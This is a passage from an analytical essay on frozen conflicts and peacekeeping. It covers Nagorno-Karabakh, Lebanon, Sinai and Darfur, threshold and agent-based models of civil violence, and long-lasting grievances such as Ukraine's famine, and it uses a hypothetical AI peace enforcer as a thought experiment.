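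The word "comfortable" also describes some Cypriots much better than others. Families are still waiting for the remains of people who disappeared in 1963 or 1974. Children with one Turkish Cypriot parent and one foreign parent often struggle to get schooling, services and permission to cross the line, because the Republic delays or rejects their applications for nationality. These children were born decades after the fighting stopped, and they do not decide whether to negotiate.

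## What happens when the enforcer leaves or the balance of power shifts?

To learn how often unsettled truces last, it is better to start from a list that includes the failures. Klosek, Bahenský and colleagues (2021), in *Frozen conflicts in world politics*, compiled such a list of frozen conflicts for 1946 to 2011, counting only those in which renewed violence remained a threat. According to the Peace Research Center Prague, which publishes the data, they left out any conflict whose first war had fewer than 500 battle deaths. They found 42 cases. Klosek and colleagues' *The Frozen Conflict Dataset* lists how each had turned out by 2011, which gives these totals:

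| Outcome by 2011 | Between two states | Between a state and a breakaway territory | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ended peacefully | 9 | 2 | 11 |
| Ended in war | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Withered away | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Still unsettled | 12 | 11 | 23 |

Peaceful endings outnumber violent ones by almost three to one, but the list counts how each dispute ended rather than whether each truce held, so it leaves out many wars. Egypt and Israel appear as a single frozen conflict that began in 1949 and ended peacefully in 1979, although they fought major wars in 1956, 1967 and 1973. The conflict between Sudan's north and south is also counted as ending peacefully, although their civil war from 1983 to 2005 killed about two million people. The cases also overlap. Five of the 19 endings date from 2003, when an American-led invasion overthrew Saddam Hussein's government in Iraq.

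The breakaway territories are more like the valley, because one side holds land that the other considers its own. Only six of those 17 conflicts had ended by 2011. Two ended peacefully when South Sudan and East Timor became independent, and two ended in war when the state reconquered Chechnya and the Tamil areas of Sri Lanka. Heavy fighting has returned since 2011 to at least four of the 11 unsettled conflicts: Nagorno-Karabakh, Israel and Palestine, and the Karen and Kachin areas of Myanmar. But in the Philippines, the main rebel group in Mindanao signed a peace agreement in 2014.

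In *Conflict Resolution in the Age of Disengagement*, Wagner (2026) reports that nearly half of civil wars that ended informally, with the fighting dying down and no treaty, did not resume. The rest did, often after a decade or more. About a third of all informal endings lasted long-term. Wagner, a doctoral researcher at the University of California, San Diego, considers this record better than most policymakers would expect. She gives no number of cases, so the rates are only a rough guide.

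Wagner argues that informal truces last when both sides would lose by fighting again, whether or not an outsider enforces them. Such a truce is in danger if one side becomes much stronger. A truce that depends on an enforcer can also fail if the enforcer leaves, or stays but does not act. In Nagorno-Karabakh, one truce collapsed after Azerbaijan grew stronger, and peacekeepers then failed to enforce the next.

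### When one side outgrows the truce

Nagorno-Karabakh was an autonomous region of Soviet Azerbaijan with a mostly Armenian population. In 1988 its leaders asked to join Armenia, and the dispute became a full-scale war as the Soviet Union broke up. The war killed between 20,000 and 30,000 people before the ceasefire in May 1994. Armenian forces then held most of the region and all or part of seven surrounding districts, about 13 percent of Azerbaijan in total. More than half a million Azerbaijanis had fled this land.

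The truce held mainly because Azerbaijan could not expect to win another war. No peacekeeping force stood between the two armies, though a few international observers visited the front from time to time. France, Russia and the United States led the mediation and proposed returning the surrounding districts to Azerbaijan and giving Karabakh an interim status and, later, a vote on its future. The Armenian side already held the land and had little reason to hurry. Azerbaijan did not want a vote that would probably confirm its loss of Karabakh.

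Azerbaijan then grew rich from oil, especially after a pipeline to the Mediterranean opened in the mid-2000s. Its economy grew from roughly twice the size of Armenia's in the mid-1990s to more than six times the size by 2014. By about 2011 it was spending more on its armed forces than Armenia's government spent on everything. It bought attack drones from Israel and Turkey. In April 2016 it captured a few positions in four days of fighting, which gave both sides some warning of how the balance had changed. Armenia's position hardened anyway, and in August 2019 Prime Minister Nikol Pashinyan told a rally in Karabakh that the region was part of Armenia.

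Azerbaijan attacked on 27 September 2020 with Turkey's open support. In 44 days it retook much of the land it had lost, including Shusha, a town on the heights above the regional capital. About 7,000 people died, most of them soldiers. Russia brokered a truce in November that also required the Armenian side to hand over the parts of the surrounding districts it still held.

The bargaining model predicts renewed war when power shifts and the terms of a truce do not, but growth alone was not enough to cause this one. South Korea has outgrown North Korea by far more than Azerbaijan outgrew Armenia, and it has not attacked. Its government does not need the North's land, and the North could do enormous damage to Seoul. Azerbaijan had lost land in the Karabakh conflict, and by 2020 it could afford a war to retake it. If Armenia had found oil instead, the ceasefire might have lasted much longer,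 even with the Azerbaijani grievance just as strong.

An AI with authority over every weapon on both sides could have stopped the 2020 offensive and saved those 7,000 lives. It would also have kept more than half a million people from returning to their homes. In four resolutions in 1993, the Security Council had demanded that the occupying forces withdraw from the districts they had taken. An AI that froze the 1994 line would therefore have protected for years an occupation that the Council had condemned.

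### When the enforcer stays but does not act

The truce of November 2020 brought 1,960 lightly armed Russian peacekeepers to what remained of Armenian-held Karabakh. They were to patrol the new front line and the Lachin corridor, the only road to Armenia. The agreement gave them a renewable five-year term but did not define when they could use force.

The Russian peacekeepers seem to have been useful at first. Russia's defence ministry counted more than 50,000 displaced Armenians who returned to Karabakh under their protection, and Azerbaijan launched no major assault on the region for almost three years. It is hard to know how much of that calm the peacekeepers produced, because Azerbaijan had just recovered most of the territory it wanted and might have paused anyway.

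The peacekeepers did not prevent smaller advances. In March 2022 Azerbaijani troops took the village of Farukh, inside the Russian zone. That December, Azerbaijanis who called themselves environmental protesters blocked the Lachin road, and in April 2023 Azerbaijan put a checkpoint on it. The peacekeepers did not reopen the road to normal traffic, and food, fuel and medicine ran short in Karabakh over the following months.

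On 19 September 2023 Azerbaijan attacked again, and the Karabakh authorities gave in the next day. More than 100,000 people, almost the entire Armenian population, fled to Armenia within about a week. The Russian peacekeepers did not resist the offensive, though they sheltered civilians and helped arrange the ceasefire. Several died when their car came under fire. The peacekeepers left in 2024, more than a year before their term was due to end.

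The two thousand lightly armed Russian peacekeepers could not have defeated Azerbaijan's army, but they had deterred it because an attack on them was an attack on Russia. By 2023 Russia was fighting in Ukraine and did not want a quarrel with Azerbaijan or Turkey. Its legal position was also weak, because Armenia's government had by then said it was ready to recognize Karabakh as part of Azerbaijan. The peacekeepers would have been fighting a state on its own territory.

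The blockade put severe pressure on Karabakh for nine months, mostly without shooting, much as one group in the valley could ruin the other by diverting the stream. Even a strong and willing enforcer can therefore fail to act because its rules do not cover what is happening.

Armenia and Azerbaijan are now closer to a settlement than at any time since 1994. Their leaders signed a joint declaration in Washington in August 2025, and their foreign ministers initialled a peace treaty. *Armenia proposes new constitution to remove preamble offending Azerbaijan*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, reports that the two countries describe their relations as "real peace" and have begun to rebuild trade. But they have not signed the treaty. Azerbaijan wants Armenia to first drop a passage in its constitution that refers to an older document calling for unification with Karabakh.

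Armenia published a draft constitution without that passage on 23 November 2026. Pashinyan needs at least six opposition votes in parliament to call a referendum on it, and he has promised to resign if he loses. The main opposition parties have rejected the draft so far. Azerbaijan's foreign minister had suggested in July that the treaty could be signed the day after the change took effect, as Ashirov reported in *Azerbaijan says peace treaty with Armenia could be signed immediately* (2026). The two countries had by then marked out nearly 13 kilometres of their border.

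If Armenia gives up its claim and both states accept the border, neither will have much to gain from another war over Karabakh. That would be close to a self-enforcing peace, and Azerbaijan would have obtained it largely by winning. The treaty would matter less to the Armenians who fled in 2023. They have the same grievance that displaced Azerbaijanis had in 1994, though Armenia is now too weak to act on it.

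The mandate of UNIFIL, the UN force set up in southern Lebanon in 1978, limited what it could enforce. After Israel and Hezbollah, an armed group backed by Iran, fought a month-long war in 2006, the Security Council assigned UNIFIL to monitor the resolution that ended the war. ABC News' *UN peacekeepers are preparing to leave southern Lebanon* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes UNIFIL's commander, Major General Diodato Abagnara, as saying, "My mandate is not to disarm Hezbollah." His task was to help the Lebanese army take control of the area.

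UNIFIL, the UN peacekeeping force in southern Lebanon, believes it helped preserve 17 years of calm, until Hamas's attack on Israel in October 2023 set off a regional war. Israel calls the mission a failure because Hezbollah built up its forces during those years. Both could be right, since calm that lets people live normally also gives armies time to prepare. UNIFIL could not stop Hezbollah's missiles or Israel's airstrikes in the war that ended in 2024 or the one that began in March 2026. Israel now occupies large parts of southern Lebanon, where its soldiers have emptied and demolished dozens of villages.

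An AI that controlled every weapon could have prevented both Hezbollah's buildup and Israel's preparations. Such control would remove the most dangerous form of growth under a truce. But population, wealth and foreign alliances would still change, and each would alter what the two sides could do to each other if the AI stopped working.

### When the enforcer leaves

After the Suez war of 1956, the UN stationed its first armed peacekeeping force on the Egyptian side of the border with Israel, because Israel would not accept it on the Israeli side. The border was mostly quiet for ten years, but the two governments settled none of their disputes. In May 1967 Egypt moved troops into Sinai and told the peacekeepers to leave. The Secretary-General, U Thant, agreed on 18 May because the force depended on Egypt's consent. Egypt then closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships, and Israel attacked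 on 5 June, before all the peacekeepers had left.

The withdrawal of UN peacekeepers from Egypt was only one cause of the 1967 war, because Egyptian troops were already moving when Egypt asked for it. For ten years, the peacekeepers at the entrance to the Straits of Tiran had given Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, an excuse to leave the waterway open, while rival Arab governments mocked him for hiding behind the UN. Once the peacekeepers left, he had to either close the straits or be seen to choose not to. An enforcer can make restraint easier for leaders by taking the choice away from them, and its departure can force them to choose in the middle of a crisis.

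A different organization, the Multinational Force and Observers, has been in Sinai since 1982. It has just over a thousand soldiers, fewer than the UN force had in 1967. The 1979 peace treaty had already settled the main dispute. Israel agreed to return Sinai, and Egypt recognized Israel and accepted limits on its troops near the border. The treaty also barred either government from expelling outside observers on its own.

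Peace between Egypt and Israel has survived the assassination of the Egyptian president who signed the treaty, a brief Islamist government in Cairo and repeated wars in Gaza. When jihadist groups became a serious threat in northern Sinai after 2011, Israel let Egypt bring in more troops than the treaty allowed, even though a similar movement of Egyptian troops had helped start a war in 1967.

The comparison cannot isolate the effect of a settlement, because other conditions also changed between the two periods. Both governments had learned from the 1973 war how destructive the dispute could be, and the United States has given both of them billions of dollars in aid since the treaty. Because the observers have never left, nobody knows whether the peace would hold without them. Settling who owned Sinai did not reconcile the two peoples, and many Egyptians remain hostile to Israel, but the two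 countries have not fought a war in the 47 years since the treaty.

Darfur, in western Sudan, is a much worse case. A war between rebels and government-backed militias that began in 2003 killed about 300,000 people there, mostly through hunger and disease. The UN and the African Union ran a joint peacekeeping mission from 2008 until its mandate ended on 31 December 2020. Some rebel groups had just signed a peace agreement, though others had refused, and Sudan's transitional government wanted the mission to leave. About two weeks after the mandate ended, attacks in and around the city of El Geneina killed some 160 people.

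In April 2023 Sudan's army went to war with the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary that had grown out of the militias of 2003. UN experts cited estimates of 10,000 to 15,000 killed in El Geneina alone that year. In October 2025 the RSF captured El Fasher, the army's last major stronghold in Darfur, after an 18-month siege, and carried out mass killings there.

That war began in Khartoum as a struggle between two generals, not because the mission ended. The peacekeepers had not reliably protected people while they were there, partly because Sudan's former government obstructed their patrols. But when they left, people in El Geneina lost what protection they had before anything had replaced it. The militias were still armed, and the land disputes behind much of the local killing were unresolved.

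### What usually follows a withdrawal

Most withdrawals do not end like Darfur's. Meiske and Ruggeri, in *What is the State of the State when UN Peacekeeping Operations Leave?*, compared trends during and after large UN missions that were sent to civil conflicts after the Cold War and have since closed. Conflict declined while the missions were there, and on average it did not change significantly in the year of withdrawal or the decade after.

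In the ten years after the missions closed, the typical country did not go back to war, but its people became less free and less safe from their own government. Scores for democracy, civil liberties, women's rights and "physical integrity" (freedom from abuses such as torture and political killing) improved during the missions but declined over that decade, which a count of renewed wars alone would not show.

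The result on conflict is encouraging, but the UN usually tries to leave places that are already becoming safer. Many departures are also partial. Meiske and Ruggeri found that 42 percent of the UN missions that closed between 1947 and 2018 had a successor, from the UN or another organization. In Liberia, the UN reduced its troops over ten years and handed security to local forces two years before the mission closed in 2018. Liberia has not returned to civil war. In Chad, the government wanted the peacekeepers gone, and they left quickly in 2010.

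Studies of smaller areas have found more violence. In *(UN-)Protected Elections* (2023), Kissling and Smidt examined local troop reductions around elections in African countries with UN missions between 2001 and 2017. They expected electoral violence to increase after the troops left but found no increase. Political violence overall, however, rose sharply for a time. They had predicted that any increase would be brief because local police or the remaining peacekeepers would adapt. Short local increases could easily be missed in national figures covering ten years, so these results need not contradict Meiske and Ruggeri's.

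The death toll was higher eight to ten years after peacekeepers arrived in an area, which Zeng attributes to their withdrawal. Most of the increase came from fighting that involved a government. The evidence is indirect, because the study counts years from the peacekeepers' arrival, not their departure. In areas with a single continuous deployment, peacekeepers stayed about six years on average, but some had left long before the eighth year and others were still there. Peacekeepers left 80 of the 516 squares of land where they had been deployed and returned after an average of five years. More than half of those 80 squares were in Liberia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where war had returned or never fully stopped.

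Cause and effect are difficult to separate in all of this work. CISS Munich's *Leaving on a High Note?* (2026), which introduces a working paper by Lena Runge, points out that violence can influence the decision to leave and that leaving can then influence the violence. Runge's example is Angola, where a UN mission closed in 1999 as the country returned to war. Research on the short-term effects of withdrawal is still at an early stage.

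None of these studies covers a sudden loss of all enforcement. Human missions usually leave over months or years, giving local forces time to take over and each side time to see how the other behaves, but an AI could fail in an afternoon. If it had disarmed both groups, they might be unable to attack immediately, but each would know that the first to rearm could have a decisive advantage. This is an inference from the commitment problem, and the closest historical case is the 18 days between U Thant's decision and the war of 1967.

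### Missions that are closing now

Peacekeeping is shrinking quickly, often for reasons that have little to do with whether the disputes are settled. Wagner reports that the UN has 40 percent fewer peacekeepers than a decade ago and announced in late 2025 that it would cut its troops and police by a further 25 percent. The two largest funders, the United States and China, are together responsible for about half of the budget and increasingly fail to pay on time or in full.

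ADF Magazine cites a count by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute of 78,633 peacekeepers in December 2025, 49 percent fewer than in 2016. The number fell by 17 percent in 2025 alone. The magazine describes all 78,633 as UN personnel, but ISS Africa's *Strengthening the safety and security of AU peacekeepers* puts the UN's total at just over 50,000, so the larger figure probably includes missions run by other organizations.

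Host governments have also ended missions. In 2023 Mali's military rulers told the UN to leave, and the Congolese president asked it to speed up its departure (Rottenberg, *Security for Whom?*). *Protection After UN Peacekeeping Mission Departures* (Global Protection Cluster, 2025) notes that the Security Council had not authorized a new peacekeeping mission in more than ten years, while violence against civilians remained high. The missions that governments still support are becoming narrower. *So Long, Farewell* (Chen, 2026) argues that minimal security operations have replaced the ambitious missions of the 1990s and 2000s, with much less attention to democracy, human rights and the rule of law. These operations are closer to the valley AI because they aim to contain violence and leave its causes to others.

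In 2025, under pressure from the United States and Israel and against Lebanon's wishes, the Security Council voted to end the mandate of UNIFIL, the UN peacekeeping force in southern Lebanon. The Lebanese army was supposed to take over security in the south, but the war of March 2026 began before it could. An agreement for Israel to withdraw in exchange for Hezbollah's disarmament has since stalled.

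On 20 November 2026 the UN Security Council expressed support for UNIFIL but named no replacement (Kossaify, *6 weeks before UNIFIL exits Lebanon, Security Council backs mission*, 2026). NEWSru.co.il reported on 3 December, in *31 декабря мандат миротворческой миссии UNIFIL истекает, и она покинет Ливан* (2026), that the mandate was still due to expire on 31 December. The force's 7,500 peacekeepers are to begin leaving the next day. About 11,000 people still live in a few villages inside the Israeli-occupied area and depend on UNIFIL convoys to reach the rest of Lebanon.

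## How can a calm society be ready to fight?

People in a calm society may not know how many of their neighbours would fight if it became safe to, because each person knows only their own intentions and perhaps those of a few relatives and friends. Social scientists have built simple models of how such a calm can end, including one in which an impartial police force stands between two hostile groups.

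### Hidden preferences

The French, Russian and Iranian revolutions surprised almost everyone, including many of the revolutionaries. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, the economist Timur Kuran (1989) attributed the surprise to preference falsification, which means hiding one's real political views to avoid punishment. In his model, each person has a private preference, which is how they would vote in a secret ballot, and a public one. They choose what to say in public by weighing the rewards and penalties they expect from other people against the discomfort of pretending. They ignore the effect on the country because one person's effect is negligible.

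The rewards for joining the opposition grow with its size. Those who hate the government most find it most painful to pretend to support it, so they join while the opposition is still small. People with milder objections wait until it is larger.

Kuran gives examples of two societies in which everyone supports the government in public, but the potential for revolution differs. In the first, the opposition would grow only if people came to expect more than 50 percent to join it, and it would then reach 80 percent. If they expected 40 percent, too few would actually join, and opposition would fall back to zero. In the second society, the tipping point is 20 percent, and beyond it everyone would join the opposition. Kuran calculates "revolutionary potential" by taking the share of people who would end up in the opposition and subtracting the share that people must expect to join before it can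 grow. The result is 0.3 for the first society and 0.8 for the second.

In this model, more discontent can lower the tipping point for a revolution but does not start one by itself, because people may still be unwilling to go first. Weaker repression can start one, and Kuran thought it had helped start the French and Iranian revolutions.

The AI in the valley punishes only violence, so members of the downstream group can say openly that the land is theirs, unless constant surveillance makes them cautious. They have more reason to hide how willing they are to fight for it, so the group can be more hostile than it looks. Pressure from their own side can also lead them to hide a willingness to compromise. Kuran's later essay *Ethnic norms and their transformation through reputational cascades* describes how people who want to protect their reputations push one another into ever stronger displays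 of ethnic loyalty. A farmer who would privately accept half the valley might therefore demand all of it in public.

### Who goes first

A cascade occurs when each person who acts makes others more willing to act. The sociologist Mark Granovetter described this process in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), a decade before Kuran. He defined a person's threshold as the number or share of other people who must act before that person will. He imagined 100 people in a square. One would riot alone, one would join if one other person was rioting, one would join two others, and so on up to a person who would join only after 99 others. The first person breaks a window, the second joins him, then the third, until all 100 are rioting.

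Granovetter then replaced the person whose threshold was one with someone whose threshold was two. This raises the average threshold only from 49.5 to 49.51, but now nobody joins the first rioter, and the riot ends with one broken window. The two crowds are almost identical, but newspapers would probably describe the first as radicals and the second as solid citizens with a lone troublemaker among them.

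A crowd can also stay calm when nearly everyone in it wants to act. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, describe a group in which every member would join as soon as one other person acted, but nobody would go first. This group is much more eager to act than Granovetter's first crowd, yet it waits indefinitely.

Macy and Evtushenko then made the simulated people slightly unpredictable, so that they sometimes acted before their thresholds were met or waited after they were met. At one of the two noise levels tested, this happened about 3 percent of the time on average. Small gaps like the one in Granovetter's second crowd no longer reliably stopped a cascade, which made the outcome easier to predict from how much people wanted to act. Cascades could also start by chance in groups with no one willing to go first. Both effects were much stronger in larger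 groups. If real people are similarly erratic, a peace that depends on nobody going first becomes less safe the longer it has to last.

### Epstein's model of civil violence

Joshua Epstein, then at the Brookings Institution, combined grievance, fear of arrest and the influence of other people's actions in a computer simulation. Epstein, Steinbruner and Parker (2001), in *Modeling Civil Violence*, presented it as work in progress, and Epstein's *Modeling civil violence* (2002) gave a revised account. About 1,100 simulated people, called agents, move around a grid of 1,600 squares with a smaller number of police officers. In the first version, the agents may rebel against a central authority. Each follows three formulas:

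- Grievance: G = H(1 − L)
- Perceived risk of arrest: P = 1 − exp(−kC/A)
- Decision: act if G − RP is greater than T

H is the agent's hardship and L is the legitimacy of the authority, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Hardship produces no grievance against an authority that people regard as fully legitimate. C is the number of officers the agent can see, and A is the number of active rebels, including the agent. The constant k is 2.3, which makes the perceived risk 90 percent for a lone rebel facing one officer. R is the agent's aversion to risk, also from 0 to 1, and T is the threshold for acting, which Epstein set at 0.1.

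Consider an agent with H = 0.9 and R = 0.3 where legitimacy is 0.8. Its grievance is 0.9 × 0.2, or 0.18, and never changes. Its behaviour depends on whom it can see:

| In view | P | RP | G − RP | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One officer, no other rebel | 0.90 | 0.27 | −0.09 | stays quiet |
| One officer, ten active agents | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.12 | acts |
| No officer | 0 | 0 | 0.18 | acts |

With one officer in view, the agent joins once seven others are active. This lowers the risk for the next agent, so a cascade can begin. Epstein had not expected aggrieved agents to behave peacefully near the police and rebel as soon as the officers moved away, but the formulas imply it.

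In long runs, quiet periods alternated with sudden outbreaks. The average gap between outbreaks was 60 rounds, with a standard deviation of 55. Gaps of more than 30 rounds closely followed an exponential distribution. With such a distribution, the expected wait for the next outbreak does not depend on how long the calm has already lasted. If an enforced peace behaved the same way, 50 years of calm would not make an outbreak in the next year less likely.

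Epstein could see tension building before each outbreak because he had access to every agent's private grievance in the simulation. Someone observing only the agents' behaviour would have seen a quiet population.

Epstein also compared a slow loss of legitimacy with a sudden one. When legitimacy fell from 0.9 to 0.2 in small steps, there was no large outbreak, because the police arrested each new rebel before others could join. Nobody left jail in these runs, so calm came with a growing prison population. When legitimacy instead dropped from 0.9 to 0.7 in one step, many agents rebelled at once, causing a large outbreak. Gradual cuts to the police, by contrast, had no effect at first, but eventually one more small cut set off a rebellion. This suggests that an enforcer reducing its presence in stages cannot assume the next stage will be safe because the last one was.

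The programmers who rebuilt the model in NetLogo, a program for writing simulations, found that calm and outbreaks alternated only if they rounded C/A down to a whole number, a step Epstein's article does not mention. With rounding, one officer deters a lone rebel but has no effect on two, so the agent in the table would need only one companion instead of seven. The outbreaks therefore require people to lose their fear abruptly once they outnumber the police. Crowds may well behave like that, but the published formula does not produce such a sudden loss of fear.

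### Two groups and a police force

Epstein's second version is closer to the valley. The population consists of two ethnic groups, and an active agent kills a member of the other group. L now stands for how far each group accepts the other's right to exist. Agents have children who inherit their group and grievance, and the police arrest killers without favoring either group.

Without police, the two groups lived mixed together in peace when L was 0.9, but when L was 0.8, one group wiped out the other in all 30 runs, and which group won was a matter of chance. Police sent in at round 50 of such a run typically created safe havens where members of both groups survived.

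Epstein also tried a heavy police presence from the start, with officers on 4 percent of the squares, or about one for every 17 or 18 agents. Both groups survived, but killing and hostility were widespread throughout. Epstein called this regime "stable, but nasty." When he removed all the police at once, one side eventually destroyed the other. The long period of policing could not have made the groups more willing to live together, because L was fixed.

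More police usually delayed the destruction of one group. Epstein ran the model 50 times at each of many police densities, with police on up to 10 percent of the squares. At 8 percent and above, some runs lasted more than 15,000 rounds with both groups surviving, while others ended within tens of rounds.

One likely reason is that agents often had no officer in view. In these runs they saw little beyond the neighbouring squares. If an agent can see the eight squares around it and officers are on 4 percent of squares at random, it has no officer in view about 72 percent of the time. With officers on 10 percent of squares, it still has none in view about 43 percent of the time. Epstein's heavy policing therefore left gaps, whereas the valley AI watches everyone.

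### Why 0.9 is peaceful and 0.8 is not

Two further results are this reference's own calculations from Epstein's formulas and settings. The first explains why a small fall in L had such a large effect. Epstein spread hardship evenly between 0 and 1. At L = 0.9, grievance is one tenth of hardship, so it can't exceed the threshold of 0.1, and nobody would kill even with no police. At L = 0.8, grievance is one fifth of hardship, so it exceeds 0.1 for the half of the population whose hardship is above 0.5.

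The settings alone therefore explain the peace at 0.9, without a cascade or balance of fear. Below 0.9 the share willing to kill rises quickly, to 9 percent at 0.89, 17 percent at 0.88 and 33 percent at 0.85. As long as the AI stopped every killing, the valley would look the same at any of these values.

The second result is that even certain arrest does not deter everyone. At L = 0.8, an agent acts if 0.2H − RP is greater than 0.1. If arrest is certain, P is 1, and an agent still acts if its risk aversion is below 0.2H − 0.1. These agents have serious grievances and very little aversion to risk. On a graph of hardship against risk aversion, they fill a triangle with a base of 0.5 and a height of 0.1. Epstein spread both values evenly between 0 and 1, so the triangle's area of 0.025 means that these agents make up 2.5 percent of the population, or about 28 of his 1,100 agents.

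The same calculation gives the share willing to kill in other situations:

| What agents can see | Perceived risk of arrest | Share willing to kill |
|---|---|---|
| Enough police to make arrest certain | 100% | 2.5% |
| One officer, no other active agent | 90% | 2.8% |
| One officer, five active agents | 37% | 7% |
| One officer, ten active agents | 21% | 12% |
| One officer, twenty active agents | 11% | 23% |
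| No officer | 0% | 50% |

Increasing the risk of arrest from 90 percent to certainty stops very few of the remaining killers. Harsher punishment might stop more. The length of a jail term has no deterrent effect in the published runs, but Epstein and colleagues suggested adding one. In the strongest form of their formula, a life sentence makes arrest seem twice as bad, which would cut the share of people who still attack from 2.5 percent to 1.25 percent. That would leave about 14 attackers in a population of 1,100 if the enforcer relied on threats. To prevent deaths, it would have to stop them physically, as the valley AI does.

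These percentages are not estimates for any real society. If the threshold were 0.15 instead of 0.1, a quarter of the population would be willing to kill if there were no police, and 0.6 percent would be willing even if arrest were certain. If the threshold were 0.2, nobody would be willing to kill, even without police. But wherever some people have strong enough grievances and little fear of the consequences, certain punishment will not deter everyone.

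### Would calm reduce the grievance?

Epstein's agents do not learn. They leave jail as aggrieved as they entered it, and ten generations of peace would not change their level of acceptance, L. Epstein and colleagues proposed, but had not yet run, an extension in which L depends on recent killings. Each group would start from a basic level, L₀, and reduce it according to the share of its members the other group had killed in each recent period. The share from the last period counts in full, the share from two periods ago is squared, the share from three periods ago is cubed, and so on. Because these shares are fractions, old killings soon count for very little.

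Suppose L₀ is 0.9 and one group has just lost a tenth of its members in a massacre. Its acceptance of the other group falls to 0.81, and 47 percent of its survivors would kill if there were no police. If an enforcer prevents all killing, acceptance is back to 0.899 three periods after the massacre, and fewer than 1 percent would kill without police. Calm has almost removed the danger by then, and the enforcer could leave after a few more periods.

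But suppose L₀ is 0.8 because the group believes the other took its land. Preventing killings can keep acceptance from falling below 0.8 but can't raise it above that, so half the group would be willing to kill however long the calm lasted. Under this rule, an enforcer would help people recover from the violence but leave the original dispute as dangerous as before. Whether real memories of violence fade so quickly is an empirical question.

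The same working paper suggested having agents fear retaliation from the other group as well as arrest. That fear could restrain both sides even without police, but the published runs don't include this kind of self-enforcing peace.

### How far the model applies

Epstein did not try to measure hardship or legitimacy, or fit the model to a real conflict. In the working paper, he and his colleagues named reconstructing events in Rwanda as a long-term aim. Fonoberova and colleagues later validated a version of the model against crime data from 5,660 US cities, and *An agent-based model of urban insurgence* builds on that version. The validation is useful evidence about crime and policing, but crime rates are a poor test of whether one ethnic group would try to destroy another.

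The model also leaves out leaders, although Kuran gave them a large role. In his account, they reveal how many people are secretly discontented, persuade others that the existing order is wrong and reward those who join. Leaders can also restrain people. Epstein acknowledged that groups may police their own members, but his model does not include this. His two groups also cannot negotiate, divide land or move apart. One group was therefore destroyed in all 30 runs partly because the agents had no other options.

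Some of the unrealistic assumptions about the police fit an AI better than they fit people. Epstein's officers never favour a group or defect, whereas in Petrograd in 1917 the soldiers sent to control the crowds deserted. *A dynamic model of nonviolent resistance strategy* adds security forces that can defect. In Serdyuk's *Genocide (Epstein Civil Unrest Model 2)*, an adaptation of the two-group version, the user can make the police up to 50 percent less likely to arrest killers from a favoured group. An AI might be less prone to defection or favouritism, though that would depend on who built and controlled it.

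An AI might also prevent cascades in a way that human police cannot. In Epstein's model, each new attacker makes the next one safer, because a fixed number of officers has more people to arrest. If the AI could stop a thousand attacks as reliably as one, the perceived risk would not fall as more people joined, so the people willing to attack would remain the 2.5 percent whom certain arrest does not deter. But if everyone learned at the same moment that the AI had stopped working, the perceived risk would drop to zero throughout the valley. With L at 0.8, half the population would then be willing to kill without waiting for anyone else to go first.

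## Do suppressed grievances fade with time?

Epstein and his colleagues suggested a rule for their simulation under which a massacre would hardly matter after a few periods of calm. Some real grievances have lasted much longer, resurfacing after decades in which almost nobody expressed them in public. Others have mostly faded within a lifetime. Time seems to explain only part of the difference.

### Famine and loyalty in Ukraine

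A famine killed more than three million people in Soviet Ukraine between 1932 and 1934, about a tenth of the population. After poor harvests, Stalin's government confiscated food from villages that had missed their grain quotas and stopped villagers from leaving to look for food. *Mass Repression and Political Loyalty* (Rozenas and Zhukov, 2019) compares 386 districts to see how the famine affected people's behaviour towards Moscow over the next eight decades.

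The districts that suffered most might already have been more hostile to Moscow, so Rozenas and Zhukov used the weather of 1931 and 1932 to estimate the famine's effect. Unusual heat, cold, drought and rain damaged crops more in some districts than in others, and more people starved where the damage was worse. Bad weather is unlikely to have depended on a district's loyalty, so they used only the differences in deaths that the weather could explain.

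The last column below gives the estimated change in opposition to Moscow when a district's death rate doubled. The unit is the standard deviation, a measure of how much districts typically differed.

| Period | Sign of opposition | Moscow's ability to punish | Change in opposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1941–44 | few camps of pro-Soviet partisans | mostly weak | +0.77 |
| 1946–58 | votes against the Soviet candidate | strong | −0.45 |
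| 1987–91 | anti-Soviet protests | mostly weak | +0.45 |
| 2002–14 | votes against pro-Russian parties | weak | +0.36 |
| 2009–13 | protests under a pro-Russian president | weak | +0.50 |

The districts where the famine had been worst were more loyal to Moscow than others when it could punish them and more hostile when it could not. Early in the German occupation, Soviet partisans met the most opposition in these districts. By 1944, after the Soviet victories at Stalingrad and Kursk, they met less opposition there than elsewhere. The link between famine deaths and protest was strongest in the winter of 1989–90, after the share of Soviet protests that led to arrests had fallen from 14 to 2 percent in five months. The link weakened in late 1990 as arrests increased again.

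People probably hid their feelings about the famine (preference falsification) rather than changing them that often, since those with the most reason to hate the government also knew best what it could do to them. In 1933 a man who visited his native village was outraged that people there had so quickly "forgotten" and "forgiven" what the authorities had done. If Rozenas and Zhukov are right, the villagers were probably too afraid to show their anger.

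Some of these results are firmer than others. The two protest results depend on the weather method, because comparing districts directly gives effects close to zero. The results for partisans and elections have the same direction with either method, though the number of partisan camps is only an indirect measure of local opinion. Bad weather might also have affected later politics in other ways, such as by causing lasting poverty. Rozenas and Zhukov checked this in western Ukraine, which had a similar climate but escaped the famine because it was outside the Soviet Union until 1939. Bad weather there did not have the same political effects.

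The study compares districts with one another, so it does not show that the grievance stayed at its original strength. Resentment could have declined everywhere and still left a gap between districts. Moscow also both caused the grievance and enforced the peace, whereas the valley AI took nobody's land.

### Inherited grievances

Most Ukrainians who voted after 2002 were too young to remember the famine. In 2017, researchers interviewed 1,246 people in three eastern provinces, where Russian-backed separatists had taken some towns in 2014. In towns the separatists had never held, people who had lost relatives in the famine opposed the separatists more than other residents did, by 0.38 points on a five-point scale. In towns the separatists had held for 90 days, the difference disappeared.

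Rozenas and Zhukov think that neighbours, friends and co-workers, as well as families, passed on the memory of the famine. Only about 20 percent of those interviewed said that relatives had died in it, and people in hard-hit areas were more anti-Russian whether or not their own families had suffered. A grievance can therefore outlast the families that first suffered the wrong if enough people around them have adopted it.

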